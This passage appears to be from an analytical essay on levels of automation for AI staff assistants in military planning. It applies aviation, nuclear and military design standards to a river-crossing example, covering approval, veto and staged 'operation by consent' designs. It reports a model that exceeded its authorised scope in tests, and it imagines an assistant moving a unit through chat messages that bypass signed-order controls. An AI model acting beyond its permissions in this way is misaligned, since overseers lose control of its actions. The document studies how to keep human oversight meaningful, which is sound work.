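An agent's permitted autonomy is what the rules and software let it do without a person, and its observed autonomy is what it does without one in use. Feng and colleagues propose certificates for permitted autonomy. A third party would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, so connecting a certified staff assistant to the order system could require a new one.

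They also propose an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's actual level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it doesn't, a person helps a little more in each round until it does, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. This makes the level depend on capability again, because the weaker of two agents with identical permissions needs more help and gets a lower level. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much a busy officer gives it.

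Under the ten-minute veto, practice can diverge from the rules. Suppose the assistant finishes five orders at 06:00 and the officer needs four minutes to check each. By 06:10 the officer has checked two, and the other three go out unchecked. All five had level 6 permission, but those three effectively went out at level 7, even though nobody changed a setting.

People also give up control as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its models, many through its coding agent. Experienced users moved from approving each action to approving actions automatically, and the longest sessions without interruption exceeded forty minutes. The same users interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual, so they had in effect exchanged approval for a veto. That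 may work well for programmers, who can often see that code is going wrong, but less well at the river, where nothing looks unusual.

A log of human interventions can easily give a false picture of this. Lassiter and Bent include a measure of how often people step in:

intervention rate = (1/N) × Σ hᵢ,

where N is the number of tasks and hᵢ can be read as 1 if a person stepped in on task i and 0 otherwise. Manual approval counts as stepping in. If every order needs a signature, the rate is 100 per cent even when the officer signs everything unread. Under the veto, a rate of 2 per cent could mean that the orders are good or that nobody is looking at them. The time between opening an order and signing it would be more informative, since nobody checks a four-page order in three seconds.

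Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent that needs only one click of approval from a user to finish a harmful task is about as risky as one that needs no approval. A safety test may still rate it as less dangerous because it can't finish the task alone.

Agents can also exceed their permissions. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On a staff, such a breach might be hard to recognise. Suppose the order system accepts only signed orders, but the assistant can also send chat messages to coordinate. At 06:00 it tells the anti-tank company that an order for the north bridge is on its way. The company commander wants to be in position by 08:00 and sets off at once, while the log shows only an unsigned order awaiting approval.

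## Which design rules still hold for staff assistants

The anti-tank company set off in response to a chat message while the order system was still holding the order for approval. The brigade had applied a well-known design rule to only one of the two channels its assistant could use. Six such rules go back to the 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues, who wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. A seventh comes from the 2014 meta-analysis. Each rule depends on an assumption about the machine or its user that doesn't always hold for a staff assistant.

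### Set the level separately for each stage

One system can automate all four stages at different levels, so under the 2000 paper's scheme, designers choose a level for each. This works if they can change one stage without affecting the others. With a staff assistant, they can do this for the first and last stages. The brigade decides whether the screen shows every report and whether the order system accepts an unsigned order, and how the officer words a request affects neither. For the two middle stages, the model writes the assessment and the recommendation as one text, and an instruction to write only the assessment separates them only as long as the model follows it.

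An engineer can separate the assessment from the options by running the model twice. In the first run, the model gets the reports and writes the assessment. In the second, it gets the assessment, including any crossing the officer has added, and writes the options.

Nuclear regulation offers a way to record such choices. Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, quote a criterion that US reviewers apply to new plants, which says the applicant should assign each function a level of automation and give the technical basis for it. The need for a very fast response is a reason to automate, while the need for human knowledge and judgement is a reason not to. A brigade could do this on one page. It might let the assistant write the assessment because the assistant reads 40 reports in seconds, and leave the choice of crossing to the commander because only the commander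 can say what losses are acceptable.

The rule of setting a level of automation for each of the four stages still holds if it also requires the software to run the stages as separate steps. Setting four levels in a design document would do little to restrain a model that answers in one pass.

### Judge human performance first, then reliability and the cost of error

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by how well people perform with it, and second by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A buyer may be tempted to reverse this order, because a model's accuracy is much easier to measure than how well officers work with it.

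Suppose two assistants use the same model, which is right in 90 per cent of its answers, but the second shows officers more of the evidence. Officers catch 2 in 10 wrong answers with the first assistant and 6 in 10 with the second, so they act on a wrong answer 8 per cent of the time with the first and 4 per cent with the second. Because the model's reliability is the same in both cases, a brigade would have to find this difference by watching officers use both assistants on problems with known answers, including some where the search has missed something.

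The second part of the rule assumes that a machine's reliability is fairly stable, but a staff assistant's reliability varies from task to task and changes with each new model. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, addresses uneven reliability in its guidelines for reviewing control rooms. If automation works better in some situations than in others, the display should show how reliable it is in the current one, for instance with a green, yellow or red code. A staff could use such a code for each type of task, but would have to run its own tests to assign the colours and repeat them after every change of model. At the river, though, the search would probably have shown green, because nothing about the 12 reports it found suggests that it missed two others.

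This rule holds as written. How serious an error would be also has to be judged for each question, because the same assistant draws up timetables and chooses where to fight.

### Automate information heavily only if it is reliable and the raw data stay visible

The river example has followed the rule throughout that the first two stages can be highly automated if the automation is reliable and the person can still see the raw data. A display should therefore highlight reports instead of filtering them.

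Requiring a search to be reliable is a weak condition, because a reliable search can still miss important reports. Suppose 14 of the 40 reports bear on the crossing and the search finds 12 of them, or 86 per cent, but the two it misses are the only ones that suggest a crossing to the south. The second condition matters more because it gives the officer a chance to find those two reports.

The NRC's guidelines describe a similar problem with a leaking tank. If the automation pumps in water as fast as it leaks out, the level stays correct and the operators may not know about the leak. The guidelines therefore call for a display of the equipment as well as the result. A well-written assessment can hide problems in the same way, so an officer needs to see the underlying reports, including those the model never received.

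The rule also assumes that everything fits on the screen and that a person can take it in. A radar picture does, and so do 40 reports, but a division might receive 4,000. Reading a random sample of the unused reports helps only when the pile is small. With 28 unused reports, two of them about fording equipment, an officer who reads 10 at random has a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one:

1 − (18 × 17) / (28 × 27) = 0.60.

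With two such reports among 3,988, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. Sorting the unused reports by place would help more, because an officer could then read the few that concern the southern bank.

The National Academies expect AI to be most useful, and least likely to leave people out of the loop, when it helps them understand events, particularly by integrating large and varied sets of data. That seems too optimistic if the user sees only the integrated result. They also warn in the same report that transparency helps only when someone is already paying attention to the system, so an officer could leave all 28 reports on the map unopened.

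The rule holds for a night's reports at a brigade. For much larger collections, it holds if modified to group the unused material by place or subject, so that a person can look through part of it.

### In risky decisions, go no further than a suggestion

For risky decisions, the 2000 paper limits automation to level 4, where the computer suggests one option and the human decides. The reasoning is that a person will compare the suggestion with their own understanding of the situation and reject it if the two conflict.

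The river-crossing reply fully satisfied this rule because it suggested a plan and left the decision to an officer. But the officer's picture of the situation came from the same reply, and the officer had nothing independent to compare it with. Any assistant that only writes text also satisfies the rule, however poor its search or misleading its display, so the rule can't help a brigade choose between two such assistants.

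The rule still restricts agents. An agent at level 4 can recommend the north bridge but can't move anyone there. The National Academies accept that a machine may sometimes have to act when a person wouldn't have time to, and give cybersecurity as an example. An agent might have to disconnect a computer within seconds of an attack. The company at the river has nearly two hours to get into position, so lack of time is no reason to let an agent send the order to move.

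As a safeguard for text-only assistants, this rule fails. For agents it holds, provided the limit covers chat messages as well as formal orders.

### Stop at analysis where failure is costly

The meta-analysis found that automation failures did the most harm when the automation chose an action as well as assessing the situation, although this result rests on two experiments. Under the rule drawn from it, the assistant would answer "Where will they cross?" but not "What should we do?" The planner would then have to work out a response, and should understand the situation better for having done so.

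This gives no protection when the analysis itself is wrong, as it was at the river. A better assessment would list every possible crossing instead of naming one likely site, give the evidence for and against each, and mark those with no evidence. The list has to come from the map, because one based on the 12 reports would omit the ford. A blank entry beside the southern ford could mean that the enemy has no interest in it or that the search failed, and an officer who sees the blank can ask which. Even if the assessment also gives the chance of a crossing at each site, the officer still has to weigh the losses, because the most likely site isn't always the one to defend.

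Under the NRC's guidelines, a decision aid should show a figure for how certain it is, together with its reasons. One suggested scale runs from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). An assistant might correctly give the north bridge 0.8 on the basis of 12 reports. The figure would describe the strength of the evidence, but the officer could easily read it as the chance that the assistant is right.

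The rule still holds if it is modified. When failure could have serious consequences, the assistant should compare the possibilities, including the unsupported ones, without recommending one. Staff can save time by letting it make a recommendation when failure would matter little, as with the layout of a timetable.

### Keep a deliberate human act before execution

If a system has largely automated a risky decision, the 2000 paper recommends leaving some of the action to the human. Its example is data link, which sends an air traffic controller's instructions to the cockpit as text. If the crew can accept an instruction and load it into the flight computer with a single "accept" button, a mistaken instruction can take effect before anyone has thought about it. Entering the instruction by hand takes longer, which gives the crew a chance to notice the mistake.

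A staff could replace its "approve" button with a short form. The officer would type the unit, place and time without looking at the draft, and the software would hold the order if the entries didn't match the draft. This would catch a wrong unit name or an arrival time that is off by an hour. It wouldn't help in the river case, where the officer would type "north bridge" and match the draft, because the whole reply had been about the north bridge.

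The extra step therefore has to bring in something the draft leaves out. Before sending the order, the officer might have to open the unused reports for one other crossing, which the software would choose from the map. If there were three possible crossings besides the north bridge, a random choice would be the southern ford a third of the time. It would be better to start with the crossing where the enemy would do the most damage.

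Officers may come to fill in any fixed form without thinking, much as the airline crews began skipping their cross-checks. Asking about a different detail each time should slow this down, though it probably won't prevent it. The NRC also has its reviewers consider whether a control should, where practical, briefly delay an action so that the user can correct a mistake. On most nights, a two-minute delay between signing and sending an order would do a brigade very little harm. But the delay only helps people who are still thinking about the order after signing it.

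The rule still holds if it is changed to require that the act make the officer look at evidence and come before every message that could move a unit.

### Vary the level with the situation

The last rule in the 2000 paper allows the level of automation to change as conditions change. It assumes that the level stays fixed until a person or system deliberately changes it. With a staff assistant, the level changes with the wording of almost every question, so an officer can keep changing it, as the rule allows, without realizing it.

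The NRC lists three kinds of trigger for a deliberate change: the operator's own judgement, measurements of the operator such as workload or task performance, and events in the plant. Operators who make the change themselves will know about it, but may be too busy to make it when it would help most. An automatic change takes no effort from operators, but they may not notice it.

According to the National Academies, the few studies comparing automatic and operator-chosen changes in the level of automation have generally favoured leaving the choice to the operator, with benefits for workload, performance and preference. Higgins and colleagues found the nuclear guidance insufficient for reviewing automatic triggers. In a review for aviation, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory (USAARL) warns that badly managed transitions can be catastrophic where the stakes are high.

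For the river crossing, an automatic trigger could be worse than none. Suppose the software detects at 06:00 that the officer is overloaded and switches from three options to one recommendation. The officer then has nothing to compare the recommendation with, just when they have the least time to look for alternatives. The NRC's example avoids this problem because operators hand their lower-priority tasks to the automation when the workload rises and concentrate on the important ones. On a staff, the assistant would take over the fuel table while the officer kept working on the crossing.

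A second reason for flexibility in the same guidelines is that operators can stay in practice by doing tasks by hand in quiet periods. A staff could write one order a week without its assistant. This should help officers keep their skill, but it won't make them aware of what is in tonight's reports. That distinction fits research cited by the National Academies, in which the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness and the time people spent working by hand mainly affected their workload.

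So the rule fails when the level changes automatically, at least for high-stakes decisions. It still holds when the officer chooses the level, provided that the screen shows the current level and the officer sets it with something more definite than the wording of a request.

### A staged design at the river

Several of these rules fit into a single design, in which the assistant shows the evidence and waits, gives an assessment and waits, and then offers options. Similarly, the automation in some new nuclear reactors starts up the plant in separate sequences, stopping after each one until an operator has checked the result and authorised the next. The NRC calls this level of automation "operation by consent".

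The guidelines require that at each stop the operator can see what the automation has done, what remains, and whether the conditions for continuing are met. The display should also list the valid choices, such as continuing, returning to an earlier task or skipping one, and the result of each. The following example, with invented times, shows how a staff assistant built this way might work.

| Time | What the assistant does | What the officer does |
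|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Maps all 40 reports, marks 12 for its own use, and stops | Opens the 4 unmarked reports pinned to the southern bank, finds the fording equipment and adds both reports (6 minutes) |
| 06:06 | Sets out the evidence for each crossing on the map, and stops | Corrects the assessment and enters the losses the commander would accept (4 minutes) |
| 06:10 | Offers three options and states what each assumes | Chooses one and asks for a draft order (3 minutes) |

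After each start-up sequence, reactor operators can read temperatures and pressures that the automation didn't generate, but the officer at the second stop has only the model's account of the reports. The first stop is therefore the most valuable, because the officer can look at the raw data before reading any interpretation of it.

The NRC describes a faster variant, "operation by exception", in which the automation checks its own work after each sequence and stops only if something unexpected happens. This would not have helped at the river, because the missing reports caused no error message and the assistant would have gone straight on to the order.

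The staged version takes 13 minutes. If reading a single complete reply takes 4, the stages add 9 minutes. If the company has to be in position by 08:00 and needs 20 minutes to prepare and 80 to get there, the order has to go out by 06:20. When the question comes at 06:00, the staged version leaves 7 minutes to check the order. If it came at 06:10, the staged version would finish at 06:23, 3 minutes too late.

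The time added over a shift depends on how many questions go through all the stages. At 9 extra minutes each, 20 questions add 3 hours, which no staff would put up with for long. If only 2 of the 20 are about high-stakes decisions, and only those go through all the stages, they add 18 minutes. Suppose the stages reduce undetected errors from 8 to 4 per cent, as in the earlier comparison of two assistants. They then save time overall if an undetected error wastes more than 225 minutes (9 / 0.04). A mistake in a fuel table seldom wastes that much time, but sending a company to the wrong end of the river would.

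### When the officer asks for the answer anyway

At 06:01 a tired officer may well type "just tell me what to do". If the software refuses, the officer can paste the reports into another assistant that has no stages. If it complies, the stages protect only the officers who would have been careful without them. In the fraction experiment, 61 per cent of the people with an assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. If the same share of officers skipped the stages, undetected errors would fall from 8 per cent to about 6.4 per cent, not to 4 (0.61 × 8 + 0.39 × 4 ≈ 6.4). Officers who click "continue" twice without reading would also gain nothing, and the log would record that they had checked.

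The NRC's guidelines also include advice against too many stops. Under them, automation should ask its users as few questions as possible, and computer-based procedures should let users move freely between steps. An experienced planner who already knows the reports would agree.

A workable compromise is to require the first stop for questions about where to fight and let the officer skip the second. An officer who skips it sees the options immediately, below a line such as "28 reports not used, 24 not opened". The first stop is more important to keep because it deals with the error that is hardest to see later, while an officer who would disagree with the assessment can often still recognize that from the options.

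The software would also have to recognise which questions are about where to fight. The language model could get this wrong, so it seems safer to give the officer separate buttons. The National Academies describe a related method called Playbook, in which operators of unmanned aircraft choose from a set of prepared behaviours, or plays. Studies found that it reduced workload, even when the plays didn't fit the situation. A staff could have a play called "compare crossings", which would always take its list of sites from the map, always show all the reports, and never recommend a site. An officer who pressed that button would know what level of automation to expect, unlike one using a chat window. By 2022 nobody had combined plays with AI based on deep learning, and their effect on situation awareness still needed research.

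### Permissions, interface, training or doctrine

A brigade that has settled on a limit can enforce it in four ways, and each of them covers a different kind of failure.

| Means | What it can do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Stop an unsigned order or message from leaving | The officer signs without reading |
| Interface | Put the evidence on the screen before the recommendation | The officer clicks through or opens another assistant |
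| Training | Give officers the habit of asking what is missing, whatever assistant they use | The habit fades, or the officer is in a hurry |
| Doctrine | Settle who decides and who is responsible | Staffs depart from it when nothing bad seems to follow |

Control-room engineers distinguish lockouts, which block inputs that could do harm, from interlocks, which make the user take steps in a certain order. A rule that the order system accepts only signed orders is a lockout, and the compulsory first stop is an interlock. Both are useful here because they work regardless of what the officer types, while an instruction in the prompt isn't guaranteed to.

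Permissions are the strongest of the four for actions but almost useless for advice, because no setting can prevent an officer from believing a paragraph. For the retrieval error at the river, the interface has the most effect because it determines whether the 28 reports are visible.

Training is weaker, but it applies to any assistant the officer uses, including one the brigade didn't choose. An instructor could, for example, hide a report like the one about the snorkel kits in an exercise and let the officers find out afterwards what they had missed. That would probably teach them more than a warning that language models make mistakes.

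Doctrine can't make anyone open a report, but it can remove the excuse that the assistant chose the bridge. It also determines what an inspector looks for. A log full of three-second signatures complies with the rule "a human approves every order", but it would show that nobody followed a rule requiring the officer to look at the unused reports for the crossing with the heaviest losses.

### What standards and military guidance require

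Among the standards for complex systems, the nuclear guidelines use levels most directly. The NRC has five levels: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. It accepts that a complex system may be at different levels at different times. For the middle three, the level determines some of what operators must be able to see. Under operation by consent, for example, they must be able to see the information they need before they authorise the next task.

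Most of the guidelines' requirements apply at any level of automation, which makes them more useful to a staff than the five levels themselves. Operators should be able to see the automation's inputs and the quality of those inputs, ask for the basis of its advice, and control the pace unless events dictate it. They should also be able to redirect or stop the automation, except where it is mandatory or does something beyond human ability. A staff assistant that showed only 5 of 40 reports would do badly on the requirement to show inputs, whatever its level.

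The rules are also up to date. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) reached its fourth revision in January 2026, and its list of updated sections does not include the one on automation. Engineers can therefore still apply the third revision's rules on inputs and stops. However, the rules cover nuclear control rooms, and no army has to follow them.

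In civil aviation, the FAA's *Automation* (2003) took a similar approach earlier. It lists levels of automation but calls for users to have an active role at every level. At a minimum, the system must keep users informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, alert them when it fails or degrades, and let them override it. A chat window that doesn't show whether it is listing options or recommending one would have trouble meeting the first requirement.

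MIL-STD-1472, the US military's main design standard, sets general human engineering criteria for military systems, subsystems, equipment and facilities, according to Document Center's *Human Engineering*. The 1999 edition, the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering*, already had a general requirement on automation. One of that edition's purposes was to minimise the skill, personnel and training time that equipment requires. A staff assistant serves this purpose when it lets a new captain draft a usable order. But the captain still needs planning skill to see what is wrong with the draft, so a staff that cut training because it had the assistant would be less protected against bad drafts.

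*MIL-STD-46855A*, a standard on the human engineering process, covers which functions go to software, hardware or a human operator. It also requires designs to provide adequate decision support, so that people seldom have to decide under uncertainty, time stress or heavy workload. Staff officers before dawn face all three, which is a fair reason to give them an assistant. But an assistant that leaves out the fording equipment makes the officer feel more certain without reducing the real uncertainty, so a brigade would need to test whether the support is adequate by examining its officers' decisions rather than their confidence.

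The National Academies report, which isn't binding, uses levels of automation to organise the evidence and treats the choice of level as a decision every designer has to make. It finds that intermediate levels are better for situation awareness than full automation but generally not enough to keep people in the loop. It therefore calls for research on how people can quickly regain situation awareness and how they can manage several AI systems at different levels. People in a command post with a staff assistant, Maven and a drone that partly steers itself already have to manage such a mix.

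Army doctrine on command and staff work sets limits for specific people and products, as in its rules on delegation and on authenticating orders. These rules apply equally to a draft from a language model and one from a captain, and they don't require anyone to agree on a level of automation. But they don't cover what happens before the draft exists, so the operations officer can authenticate the order to the north bridge in good faith without knowing that 28 reports went unread. A unit could close this gap in its standing procedure by requiring every order drafted with an assistant to state how many of the total reports the model received and who looked at the rest.
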